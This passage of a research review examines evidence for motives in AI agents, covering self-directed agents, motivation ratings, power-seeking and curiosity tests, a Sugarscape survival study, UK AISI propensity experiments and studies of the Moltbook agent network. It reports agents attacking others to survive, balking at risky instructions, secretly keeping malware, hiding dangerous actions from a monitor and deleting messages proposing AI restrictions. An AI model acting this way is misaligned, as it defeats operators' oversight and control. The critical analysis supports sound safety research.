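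Ye and colleagues then used coverage as a reward, with one exploration exercise for every five tasks. Qwen3-4B completed 77.2% of tasks after this mixed training, compared with 73.9% after task training alone. When it could explore before starting a task, its success rate rose to 79.5% with mixed training but fell slightly to 73.5% with task training alone. A version rewarded only for exploring completed 48.7% of tasks, up from 23.4% before any training.

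The researchers also examined failed attempts. In these, task-trained agents repeated an earlier action 63.4% of the time and never recovered from an error. For agents that had also trained on exploration, repetition fell to 24.9% and recovery rose to 20.1%.

Unlike the bonuses in the game experiments, a coverage reward is given only for discoveries on a list, so a television showing static wouldn't distract the agent unless the static was on the list. Writing the list is easy for a simulated kitchen but much harder for a forum where nobody knows in advance what is worth discovering. The experiment shows that developers can train a language model to investigate more, but not that the model came to value discovery when nothing depended on it.

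### Agents with built-in needs

Some recent designs give a language-model agent explicit drives without retraining the model. *Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent with drives for curiosity, mastery and relatedness (maintaining meaningful connections with users). A supervising program sets goals, stores memories and writes the agent's rewards as sentences. In one example, the agent opened a breathing exercise for a stressed user and then praised itself for honouring its creed.

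Sun and colleagues ran a prototype for 36 hours in an offline browser. While the user was idle for one six-hour period, it carried out 13 tasks of its own, such as reading documentation and reorganising its memory. One goal it set itself was to publish a reading list on a community forum and reply to the first three comments.

That goal is close to what we would expect from a sociable agent, but it is weak evidence that a relatedness drive works. Relatedness appears in the description of the agent's drives, but the listed parts of its reward are only curiosity, mastery and coherence. The agent also started with the goal of becoming a "knowledgeable and trustworthy desk companion", which alone could explain the forum plan. The user was a stream of synthetic data, so the agent had nobody to connect with. Sun and colleagues call the study exploratory and didn't test the agent with each drive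 removed, which would show what the drives contributed.

Mikeda and Goertzel (2026), in *A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI*, propose a more detailed design but haven't tested it as a complete system. Their agent would have needs for competence, certainty, affiliation and care for the user, among others. It would try to keep each need within an acceptable range, as a body regulates its temperature, instead of maximising it. The further a need fell below its target, the stronger the agent's urge to act on it would be.

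Under this design, an agent would have no reason to keep a conversation going once its need for affiliation was satisfied, unlike an agent rewarded for every reply. Mikeda and Goertzel also let the agent choose to stay silent, empathise, ask a question or challenge a belief. Their meditation guide might stay silent because that best served its needs, while their research assistant would ask about a vague request in order to reduce its uncertainty.

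They intend strong objections, especially about safety, to work almost like a veto. But in their scoring formula, an objection only reduces the contribution of its own goal, which is then added to the others. The agent could still choose an action despite a strong safety objection if the action scored highly enough on affiliation and care. Designers would have to enter the objection under every goal, or else face the problem with simple averages that arose for Byrnes's paperclip AI.

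### From small worlds to a general agent

Experiments in small simulated worlds are a good way to show that a drive is sufficient for a behaviour. Because researchers wrote the whole reward function, they know that the *Mario* agent got no reward for staying alive and that the apple-gathering agent got none for helping. By contrast, a chatbot that seems curious or helpful might have learned to act that way from any of millions of texts.

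These experiments are much worse at showing how often the behaviour would appear elsewhere. Burda and colleagues point out that game designers use novelty to lead players through the game, which is probably why the curious agent earned so many points. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, where novelty and points were less closely connected, it did worse than an agent acting at random. Nobody has designed the internet so that following surprises leads an agent to useful skills or good relations with people.

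The apple-gathering agents also had few alternatives. They could influence only a handful of neighbours, and couldn't deceive them under a new name or replace them with machines. A general agent with the same influence reward could try both.

The influence experiments don't settle the dispute between Cannell and Byrnes either. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, but they defined it as influence over other agents. Cannell's claim is about agents rewarded for control in general, over doors, tools and apples as well as other agents.

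## Experiments on what language models choose and prefer

Researchers can't read a language model's motives from a reward function they wrote, so they give it choices and see what it picks.

When a model prefers one option, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have a motive that favours the option, it may be imitating what a person in its position would write, or something in the prompt may have led it to that choice. If the model has a motive, its preference should persist when the wording and setting change, and it should be willing to give something up for the option. If it is imitating people, it should show human patterns even where they make no sense for a model. If the prompt caused the preference, changing the prompt should change the preference.

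These explanations can overlap. A model might have learned a motive from human text, as the persona selection model predicts, and a prompt might bring it out. This would still count as a motive in the minimal sense, but it is harder to tell whether it would keep influencing the model in situations unlike those in the text.

### Agents left to themselves

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each without giving them a task. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the note an agent wrote at the end of one cycle became its input for the next. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply, but they couldn't run code.

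The prompt read, "You have no external task and can do what you want." It also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", required it to "proactively choose what to explore", and included the word "Enjoy!"

All 18 agents found something to do:

- Seven worked on projects. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, studied ant colonies and proposed a search algorithm in which simulated ants leave a scent that repels other ants. It wrote a program to test the idea, then found four bugs by working through the code in its head.
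- Four experimented on themselves. An agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It read its own notes instead, and called the result an "exciting discovery".
- Seven wrote philosophy about their own nature. One, running Claude Opus 4.1, went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems and theories of consciousness.

The choice depended heavily on the model, and so did the number of messages.

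| Model | Messages to the operator per run | What the three runs did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | Two self-experiments, one philosophy |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 7.7 | Three philosophy |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3 | Two philosophy, one self-experiment |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | Three projects |
| Grok 4 | 2.0 | One of each |
| o3 | 0.7 | Three projects |

This adds up to about 79 messages, or more than four per run. Szeider doesn't count the reasons for them but describes some exchanges. The Gemini agent asked what its purpose was, requested examples of emergence (complex behaviour arising from simple rules), and checked a definition with the operator. The Opus agent treated the operator as a debating partner. When the operator challenged its use of Gödel's theorems, it conceded a taste for "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections". It later asked what would count as winning in their interaction.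 The operator answered that the game couldn't be infinite, "since I'm mortal", and the agent began writing about how limited time creates meaning.

Sending these messages looks sociable, but most of them could also have been a way to get information. The models that sent the most messages were also the ones that mostly wrote philosophy or studied themselves. An agent writing philosophy has little to test its ideas against except someone else's opinion, while an agent designing an algorithm can check its own work. The operator could test for a wish for company by answering every message with "OK", since an agent that only wanted information should soon stop sending messages.

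The operator's replies also influenced what the agents did. The operator told the Gemini agent that the point was to see "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

Szeider also tested how much the agents' self-descriptions depended on the preceding text. After the tenth cycle, a model continued from its own or another model's history and rated its own level of experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). Grok 4 gave itself 1 when it continued its own runs, but an average of 9.3 when it continued Claude Sonnet 4's. Its self-description followed the character in the transcript, as we would expect if it were imitating that character.

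The choice of activity is better evidence of something stable in the models, since all six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects and all three Opus runs produced philosophy. Szeider attributes these tendencies mainly to training. The study used a single prompt and only three runs per model, so we can't tell from it whether the tendencies would persist if the prompt were worded differently.

No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its limits or tried to keep going after the session. This is only weak evidence against instrumental convergence, because over ten cycles with no demanding goal, the agents had little to gain from more power.

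### The same freedom with work to do

The agents in *Read and Ignore* showed much less initiative. They nearly always read the public-service records, but they produced a file or set themselves a task in only 18.7% of the 1,800 runs without a task. Most runs reached the limit, usually 50 turns, with nothing written, and the agents spent more than a quarter of all turns rereading files. In 32.4% of runs, they said they needed an instruction.

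The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Szeider's agents could work only on their own text, so writing an essay about the Ship of Theseus was a way of being active. *Read and Ignore* would have classed the same essay as reflection, which it doesn't count as producing anything.

The prompts also differed. Szeider's told agents to choose something to explore, while those in *Read and Ignore* were "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task", and "Explore the environment and decide what to do". Szeider's prompt gives more direction to an agent that follows instructions closely.

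The records may also have made the agents more hesitant, since they concerned budgets, hospital staffing, courses and waterways, and a cautious assistant might want permission before changing them. With the same prompts in an almost empty workspace, only 1.2% of runs included a statement that the agent needed an instruction. But the agents had no way to message anyone, so a run in which the agent would have asked a question counted as inaction. In Szeider's study, it would have counted as a message.

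Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in both studies and behaved so differently that either one alone might give a misleading impression of it. With Szeider's prompt, it examined its own mind and wrote to the operator almost once per cycle. In *Read and Ignore*, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped. It produced something in 32.2% of runs with the records and 10.7% without them.

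Even small changes in wording affected the responses. In 60% of runs in the education setting with the original prompt, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that it needed an instruction. This fell to 0% with one rewording of "Do what you want" and rose to 100% with another. Each model's general style varied less. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, often produced something under every wording, but the files it wrote were always empty or generic.

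Most of the ten models were small or are now old, so their idleness may not be typical of current systems. When the researchers later told agents, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," most of the models still did very little. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had replaced Claude Sonnet 4, worked on at least one pending problem in 87% of runs, though in 35% it wrote a file that contradicted the records. Task training could explain some of the idleness, since Ye and colleagues found that it made small models explore less when they had no task, but the newer Claude models show that idleness isn't inevitable.

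In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks over many runs. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs that identified square numbers. These are common exercises in the text such models learn from, so the model was most likely imitating that text. The agent explored the files around it only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then often got stuck rereading the same ones. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent changed its next task accordingly, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

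### How motivated a model says it is

Another approach is to ask the models. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, had five models rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and small versions of Llama and Mistral, all now several generations old. They tended to give high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion. When the researchers asked again, the two sets of ratings correlated at about 0.88 on average.

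The ratings also predicted choices. In separate sessions, the researchers offered a model two tasks and told it to pick one and do it. The larger the gap between its earlier ratings, the more likely it was to pick the task it had rated higher. When a model picked the same task twice, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average, but when it switched, there was no clear difference between the ratings.

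This is good evidence for a motive in the minimal sense, because an answer in one conversation predicted a choice in another. But the researchers stopped each model as soon as it had chosen, so they didn't find out whether it would give anything up to do the task it preferred.

Ratings were also correlated with performance, as scored by another language model. The correlation was 0.33 for ratings given before the task and 0.41 for those given afterwards, when the model could see its own answer. Squared, these figures mean that the ratings account for 11% to 17% of the variation in performance. Difficulty could produce this correlation even if motivation had no effect, since a model that can't count to a billion may rate that task low and also do it badly.

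To rule this out, Nahum and colleagues kept the tasks the same and added a sentence or two before them. Promising $1,000 or threatening punishment raised the models' ratings and made them more likely to choose the task. Telling them the task was probably too difficult and there was "no point in trying hard" did the opposite, and also made their answers shorter and worse. The encouraging messages had mixed effects on the quality of the work.

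A model can't spend $1,000, so its response to money looks like imitation of people. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money had a stronger effect than the promise of gaining it, as it does for many people. The effect of the discouraging message is simpler to explain, because telling a model there is no point in trying hard is close to telling it not to try.

Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people how motivated a typical human, or a typical AI, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people expected of humans and 0.39 with what they expected of AI. People expected humans, but not AI systems, to be motivated to volunteer at an animal shelter. The models' motivation ratings for this task were high, although they couldn't physically do it.

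So these models had stable preferences that predicted some of their choices, and they probably learned many of those preferences from people. We would expect both if the persona selection model is right.

### Tests for curiosity and power-seeking

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They wanted to measure motives that might lead an AI to escape human control, and they included curiosity and power-seeking. Two tasks measured each motive, with scores from 0 to 1:

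- For open curiosity, the model received 200 ambiguous questions. Its score was the share for which it asked the user to clarify.
- For curiosity at a price, it answered 150 multiple-choice questions about whether to explore something unknown despite a cost to safety.
- For power as an end, it answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions about situations in which it had no obvious task to complete. Its score was the share of answers that favoured power.
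- For power as a means, it planned a task over several turns while the pressure on it increased. It scored higher if its plans gathered resources or expanded its own powers, and higher still if they did so early and without much prompting.

Curiosity scores were generally low. Power-seeking scores were intermediate and varied considerably between models. Favouring AI over people and flattering users were more common, and many models scored around 0.5 or higher on these. For three Qwen models that could answer with or without reasoning first, reasoning raised the average score across all the study's five motives by 18% to 33%.

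The low curiosity scores are hard to interpret. Asking what a user means is good practice for an assistant whatever its motives, and a model that doesn't ask may be overconfident rather than incurious. The questions about exploring when it has a downside are a better test, since a curious agent would have to accept that downside. But the model only has to say what it would do. Developers train models to give cautious answers, so a low score might reflect that training and poorly predict what the model would do with a real unexplored folder.

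The planning task comes closer to testing behaviour. If a model gathers resources before anyone puts pressure on it, pressure can't explain why. But asking for a bigger budget can be a normal part of a good plan. Bostrom argues that even an agent that doesn't value power for its own sake would gather resources, so the task can't show that a model values power in that way.

Huang and colleagues also ran 400 simulated cases in which an agent could do something dangerous and hide it from a monitor. A model's overall risk score correlated at 0.84 with how often it did so. That score is the product of motive, capability and skill at avoiding detection, so the correlation doesn't validate the motive tests on their own.

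The prompt can also explain some of the behaviour in these cases. In one case, which the paper attributes to curiosity, a user asks an agent to analyse malware and destroy it, and the agent secretly keeps a copy. But the system prompt shown for this case directs the agent to archive the dangerous code in a hidden folder before deleting the sample, so an agent with no curiosity could have done the same thing by following instructions.

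### Staying alive in a simulated world

Survival is a useful motive to test because instrumental convergence and human text both predict it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed eight language models in a version of Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which agents gather food on a grid. Every action used energy, and agents died when they ran out. They could also share energy, reproduce, send messages, or kill another agent and take its energy. The basic prompt explained these rules but gave no goal.

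When energy was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. Agents running GPT-4.1 mini settled down once they had plenty, while those running GPT-4o kept exploring. This continued exploration resembles curiosity, since the agents no longer needed to search for food.

The researchers then told agents to collect a treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version but crossed a poison zone in the other, and the prompt warned that an agent stepping into the zone would "die soon". In a separate test, two starving agents stood next to each other with no food in the world. The table gives the share of runs in which agents pursued the treasure, then the share in which they attacked.

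| Model | Treasure, safe path | Treasure, poison | Attack, basic prompt | Attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33% | 83% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
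| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the task threatened their survival, three models' compliance fell from 100% to 33%. Three others, among the more capable models, obeyed every time. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six runs per condition. If so, compliance fell from six runs to two.

A survival motive is one explanation, but the warning could also have made the task seem pointless or mistaken. Agents with perfect compliance advanced only 6.7 squares on average in the poison version, compared with as many as 14 on the safe path, and may have died before reaching the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would also have had a reason to hesitate, since it couldn't collect the treasure if it died.

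The pattern across the two tests is also hard to explain by a survival motive alone. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to risk the poison but never attacked. Gemini 2.5 Pro always took the risk, but attacked in half its runs. Concern for others may explain part of this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of the starvation runs.

The "game" prompt, which added only the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game," reduced GPT-4o's attacks from 83% of runs to 17%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the original attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct, which faded when the agent believed its life wasn't at stake. It is at least as likely that the agents attacked because the basic prompt read like a survival story. It told them that they could die and could "attack and kill" each other, then asked for their "thoughts and feelings". One attacker wrote, "Apologies,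 but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Replacing "kill" with milder words made little difference in early trials.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to survive. If they are right, the models may have learned a real tendency to protect themselves, but one that depends on whether the situation resembles a story about survival. A superintelligence that wanted to survive so it could keep making titanium cubes would still want to survive if someone called its situation a game, and it would check whether the threat was real.

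### Goals, threats and instructions

UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* describes a much larger experiment on what affects models' behaviour, and *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The researchers put 23 models in 11 settings where the models could do something their operators wouldn't want, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting the AI. They randomly switched 12 features of the settings on and off across more than 600,000 evaluations.

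Six of the features should matter to an AI pursuing goals, including a conflict between its aims and its operators', a threat to its continued operation, and whether anyone is monitoring it. The other six don't change its incentives. They include the date of the scenario and an explicit instruction not to do anything people would disapprove of.

Each group of features explained about half of the changes in behaviour, though the goal-related group's share ranged from about 30% to 70% across models. The most influential goal-related features were giving the AI an explicit aim and implying that the humans wanted something different. Each multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour by about 1.5, which would raise a rate of 10% of runs to about 14%. In the other group, the strongest features were the instruction against misbehaviour and an instruction about whether to act independently or consult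 people.

The models responded to incentives roughly as a goal-directed agent would, and they did so across many settings. But the researchers often supplied the goal themselves, for example by telling the AI to pursue "global coordination". An AI that misbehaves more after receiving such a goal may be taking its assignment too seriously rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The threat to the AI's continued operation wasn't one of the two strongest goal-related features, which is a reason not to read too much into the Sugarscape results.

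UK AISI notes that a different choice of features might have given a different split. It also leaves open why goal conflict has an effect. The model may be defending its aim, or the mention of a conflict may draw its attention to the option of deleting messages. It may also be imitating the many stories in which an AI turns against people who interfere with its plans. To separate these explanations, researchers could create conflicts that matter just as much to an agent's goal but don't resemble those stories, such as a routine change to a spreadsheet formula.

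Järviniemi and colleagues didn't find that goal-related features became more or less important as models grew more capable. They found some evidence that more capable models were more sensitive to goal conflict, but this varied considerably between models.

### Rewards now or later

Patience affects how much an agent would do to have influence in the distant future, and researchers have begun to measure it in language models. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard psychological questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. From the answers they estimated $k$ in the hyperbolic discount $1/(1+kt)$, where $t$ is the delay and a higher $k$ means greater impatience.

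People had a $k$ of about 0.013, and the models' $k$ was three to eight times lower. If time is measured in days, a typical person would value $100 received in 60 days at about $56 today, and a model with a $k$ of 0.004 would value it at about $81.

Taken literally, this result means that language models are more patient than people. It also suggests that they aren't simply imitating average human behaviour, although they might be imitating financial advice, which usually recommends waiting. The models don't need the money and never receive it, so their answers may only reflect a judgement about what a sensible person should choose.

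The preference was also unstable. When the models reasoned before answering, a version with 4 billion parameters became more impatient and one with 8 billion became more patient. When choosing between money today and a larger sum later, a consistent agent should become more willing to wait as the later sum grows and less willing as the delay gets longer. Most of the models tested in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) didn't show this pattern, so a single number for their patience means very little.

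*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok 3 mini, chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. Models that reasoned correctly about time also tended to favour the future when deciding for themselves as an AI.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then tested whether models could apply a deadline. They offered 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the money had to arrive within one to five years, only the $20,000 would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time, largely because of the order of the options. Leading models such as o3, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 95–100% of cases. Some smaller Claude models also did so, but apparently by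 following a simple rule that failed with longer deadlines.

The researchers also found a pattern in Qwen3-4B's internal activity associated with preferring the long term. Adding this pattern during processing raised the relative odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. So the model contains something that affects how it weighs the future, which is close to a motive in the minimal sense. But the pattern might only make the model write like someone who takes a long view, since adding it also shifted open-ended answers from dealing with urgent problems to discussing strategy.

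An agent's patience would be easier to judge if waiting meant giving something up. Researchers could give an agent 100 steps and have it choose between several small jobs and a long preparation for a larger one, with its score depending on what it finished. If it chose to prepare however the choice was worded, and kept preparing when the small jobs became more tempting, its patience would be affecting its behavior. Researchers could also offer the choice before the steps began and again once a small job was available, to see whether the agent changed its mind like the one with mixed discount factors.

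## Observations of AI agents on their own social network

In the experiments on language models, researchers decided what each agent could do and who, if anyone, would answer it. Moltbook, which its co-founder Matt Schlicht opened in late January 2026, gave a very large number of agents a place to talk to each other. As on Reddit, members post in topic-based communities, comment and vote, but Moltbook's rules reserve these activities for AI agents, and people can only watch. Within days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete.

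Excitement about Moltbook was brief, with activity peaking on February 11, when 33,790 agents posted or commented. On March 10, Meta agreed to buy the site and bring its team into Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). In Associated Press' *Meta to acquire Moltbook, the social network for AI agents* (2026), Meta said it hoped for "new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership.

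### How an agent joins

Agents join Moltbook when their owners set them up to, rather than finding the site themselves, according to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026). The owner installs OpenClaw, a free program that runs an AI agent on their computer, and adds Moltbook as a "skill", which is a text file of instructions. The agent then registers an account, and the owner confirms it by email and with a post on X.

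The skill file includes an instruction to add Moltbook to the agent's heartbeat, a timer that wakes the agent at set intervals to work through a checklist. At each visit, the agent downloads the latest checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it. It looks at the feed and may comment or write a post. Until February 5 the instructions scheduled a visit about every four hours, and after that every 30 minutes. This raised the number of scheduled visits from about 6 a day to 48 without any change to the agents.

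A visit to Moltbook therefore shows that an owner installed the skill and that the timer went off. It is not evidence that the agent wanted company or was curious about other agents. The agent's behavior there could reveal more, but the instructions influence that too. They include the claim that "communities need participation to thrive", a call to "be the friend who shows up", and suggested topics such as "AI/agent life".

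In Moltbook's first days, readers couldn't be certain that an agent had written a given post. The security company Wiz found that the site's database was unprotected and that about 17,000 people were behind its claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media reported that anyone could use the unprotected database to post as any agent.

Zerhoudi and colleagues later found that almost every one of 106,916 X accounts linked to Moltbook controlled a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had no custom profile picture and no description.

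### What the agents wrote

In *Humans welcome to observe*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the first measurements, using 44,411 posts and 12,209 communities from before February 1. Most of these appeared in two days, and agents created 6,985 communities in one hour on January 30. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts by topic, after finding that it agreed with human judges on 92% of a sample.

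Greetings and small talk made up 32% of posts, abstract opinions 20%, technology 12%, and discussion of the agents' own identity, memory or consciousness 11%. The number of posts is a poor measure of how many agents had something to say, since one agent published 4,535 near-identical posts less than ten seconds apart.

In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 122,438 posts made up to February 4 and grouped the English post titles into six themes. The largest was consciousness and identity (31%), followed by building software tools (22%), tokens and trading (18%), greetings and community rituals (16%), security (8%) and helping people (5%).

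The share of posts about identity is almost three times as high as in the first study. The agents may have changed what they post about, but the methods also differed. Jiang and colleagues judged each post as a whole and had a separate category for other abstract opinions, while Li and colleagues used only the posts' titles. Neither figure reliably measures how often agents reflect on their existence.

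Some posts sound like instrumental convergence. One agent wanted to be the first to "pay my own server bills", and others described losing their memory between sessions as a threat to who they were. Li and colleagues conclude that such agents had acquired survival drives. That goes well beyond the evidence, which consists of what the agents wrote. An agent could write such posts by imitating science fiction, or because its owner was promoting a token. The researchers note that they treated all activity as autonomous, though some may not have been. If an agent spent its own earnings on a server without anyone suggesting it, that would be much better evidence.

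### Whether they answered each other

The discourse study also mapped who responded to whom, counting a connection from one agent to another whenever the first commented on the second's post or replied to its comment. Among 22,021 agents, only 12.9% of connections were reciprocal. The typical agent had 5 connections, while the busiest had 16,879. A few agents attracted much of the attention. One of them, eudaemon_0, offered to help others find their way around the site, and 1,244 agents responded to it.

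Other studies found even lower reciprocity, between about 1% and 3%, but they didn't all count the same thing. Suppose one agent comments on a post and the post's author replies underneath. Li and colleagues would count that as a connection in both directions. The study with the lowest figure, 1.1%, would do so only if the author also commented on one of the other agent's posts, so its figure is closer to a measure of how often agents comment on each other's posts than of how often they converse.

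Zerhoudi and colleagues collected the largest of these datasets, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days. They compared Moltbook with published figures for sites that people use.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Threads with comments in which the post's author also comments | 8.6% | About 30–40% on Reddit |
| Connections that run in both directions | 3.3% | 30–60% on Reddit, 22% on Twitter |
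| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% on Reddit |

The Twitter figure isn't a fair comparison because it covers people following each other, which takes less effort than writing a comment. The difference in how often authors return to their own threads is harder to dismiss. In 86% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also argue that the comments had little to do with the posts. Half of first comments arrived within about a minute, but a language model can read a post and answer it in that time. A program trained on human arguments detected no argumentative link between 65% of comments and what they replied to, but it would presumably also detect none between a post and a friendly greeting left in reply.

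The paper's other evidence is that comments shared few words with posts. It reports the overlap as 0.69% in one place and 3.2% in another. Even a relevant comment can score this low, because the measure divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. If a post has 100 distinct words and a comment has 20, of which 5 also appear in the post, the overlap is 5/115, or 4.3%, though those five words could cover the whole subject of the discussion. Without the same measurement for Reddit comments, it is hard to tell whether the reported overlap is unusually low.

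As a whole, the site looks more human. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyse over 4 million posts and find that a few posts and agents get most of the attention, and that interest in a post fades over time, much as on human sites. One difference is that upvotes grow more slowly than the discussion. These similarities don't require humanlike motives, because a feed that shows popular posts to more readers can make attention unequal whatever the readers want.

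### Whether contact changed them

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) followed 148,335 agents for a month and tested whether they wrote about the interests in their own profiles. As a baseline, it compared profiles with the writing of randomly chosen agents and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these random pairs exceeded. When agents' writing was compared with their own profiles, 5.8% of posts and 11% of comments exceeded the threshold. An agent's posts were barely more likely to match its own profile than a randomly chosen agent's.

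The match also weakened over time. In agents that were active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh. It fell further after an agent's most popular post, from 0.345 to 0.256 on average, with declines in 71% of agents. Agents with high overall scores wrote up to 60% of their posts after their most popular one. Feng and colleagues interpret this as a response to social reward, much as people post more after getting approval.

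One simpler explanation is that agents began posting code to create a digital token. These posts made up 57.2% of the dataset, and agents published over 350,000 of them on February 9 alone. An agent that wrote a popular post in the first week and then started posting this code would seem to abandon its interests, even if upvotes had no effect on it.

Early posts were also more likely to be popular, since the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90% to 32% when the heartbeat sped up. If an agent's most popular post tends to come early, most of its other posts will come later. Researchers could settle this by giving upvotes to randomly chosen posts, as others have done on a site for humans.

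The votes are also questionable. Jiang and colleagues recorded 316,857 upvotes on one January post, but Zerhoudi and colleagues, whose data also start in January, found no post with more than 7,858.

The evidence on norms is more convincing. When the token posts spread into communities about other topics, some agents objected, including one that complained of "mbc-20 mint spam — zero actual conversations". Of 886 posts discussing the spread in such communities, 305 were complaints, some from communities the token posts hadn't reached. Agents noticed what others were doing and had standards for it, though they could have learned to complain about spam from the many people who do so online.

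Feng and colleagues compared the emotions expressed on Moltbook with those on Reddit. The agents expressed more joy and trust, and people expressed more anger, especially in comments. Most hostile comments on Moltbook got no reply, but hostility seemed to spread within threads. When the original post was hostile, 13.7% of comments were too, compared with 3.6% otherwise. The agents may have been reacting to each other's tone, or certain subjects may have provoked hostility in both posts and comments.

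There is some evidence that agents changed after contact with others, but none of these studies shows that the contact caused a lasting change. They also don't show that people on Reddit would have kept closer to their profiles, because Feng and colleagues didn't measure that.

### Telling agents from their owners by their timing

Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to work out which posts the agents had written without human prompting. The study covers 91,792 posts by 22,020 agents up to February 5, almost all from the period of four-hourly visits. An agent that simply follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, whereas an owner might tell it to post at any time. The study measures this with the coefficient of variation:

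$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the gaps between posts}}{\text{average gap}}$$

Ning Li measures how regularly an agent posts by the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between its posts, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours have a CoV of about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have a CoV of 1.3, though both sets average 4 hours. Li treats agents below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as prompted by people, and those in between as mixed. Only 7,807 agents had posted the three times needed for a score. Li classified 26.5% of these as autonomous, 36.7% as mixed and 36.8% as human-prompted.

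Ning Li then traced six viral themes to their first posts. The posts about consciousness, cryptocurrency and a religion called Crustafarianism began with agents that posted irregularly. Hostility to humans began with an agent in the mixed group. The other two themes, a secret language and agents' talk of "my human", began with agents that had posted too rarely to score. Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven".

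That conclusion goes further than the result supports. None of the four agents with scores was in the autonomous group, but only about a quarter of all scored agents were. Four scored agents picked at random would all fall outside that group 29% of the time ($0.735^4$).

The measure also doesn't separate owners from agents as cleanly as it might seem to. Suppose an agent visits every four hours and posts on each visit with probability $p$, without any human involvement. The CoV of its gaps is then

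$$\sqrt{1-p}$$

If an agent posts on a quarter of its visits, its coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.87. That would put it in the mixed group, close to the agent that first wrote about hostility to humans, which had a CoV of 0.88. An agent that posted in bursts, whenever it found an interesting discussion, could easily have a CoV above 1.

A regular rhythm doesn't rule out human influence either. An owner could write "argue that humans are obsolete" into the agent's personality file, and the heartbeat would then prompt the agent to act without further intervention. The method can at best detect when a person intervened, not what the person told the agent beforehand.

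Ning Li's main check on the method uses a security shutdown that began on January 31. Ning Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the times in the paper imply about 68. Owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards, and 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours were in the irregular group, compared with 36.9% overall. But the shutdown itself could have made them look irregular. An agent that posted exactly every four hours, five times before the shutdown and four times after it, would have seven gaps of 4 hours and one of about 68, giving a CoV of about 1.8. Unless the calculation left out the long gap, the method would count this perfectly regular agent as human-prompted.

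Posts hostile to humans also became rarer after the shutdown, falling from 0.43% to 0.14%. Ning Li takes this as a sign that such posts depended on human effort. But the phrase "my human" also became much rarer, and Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's own instructions.

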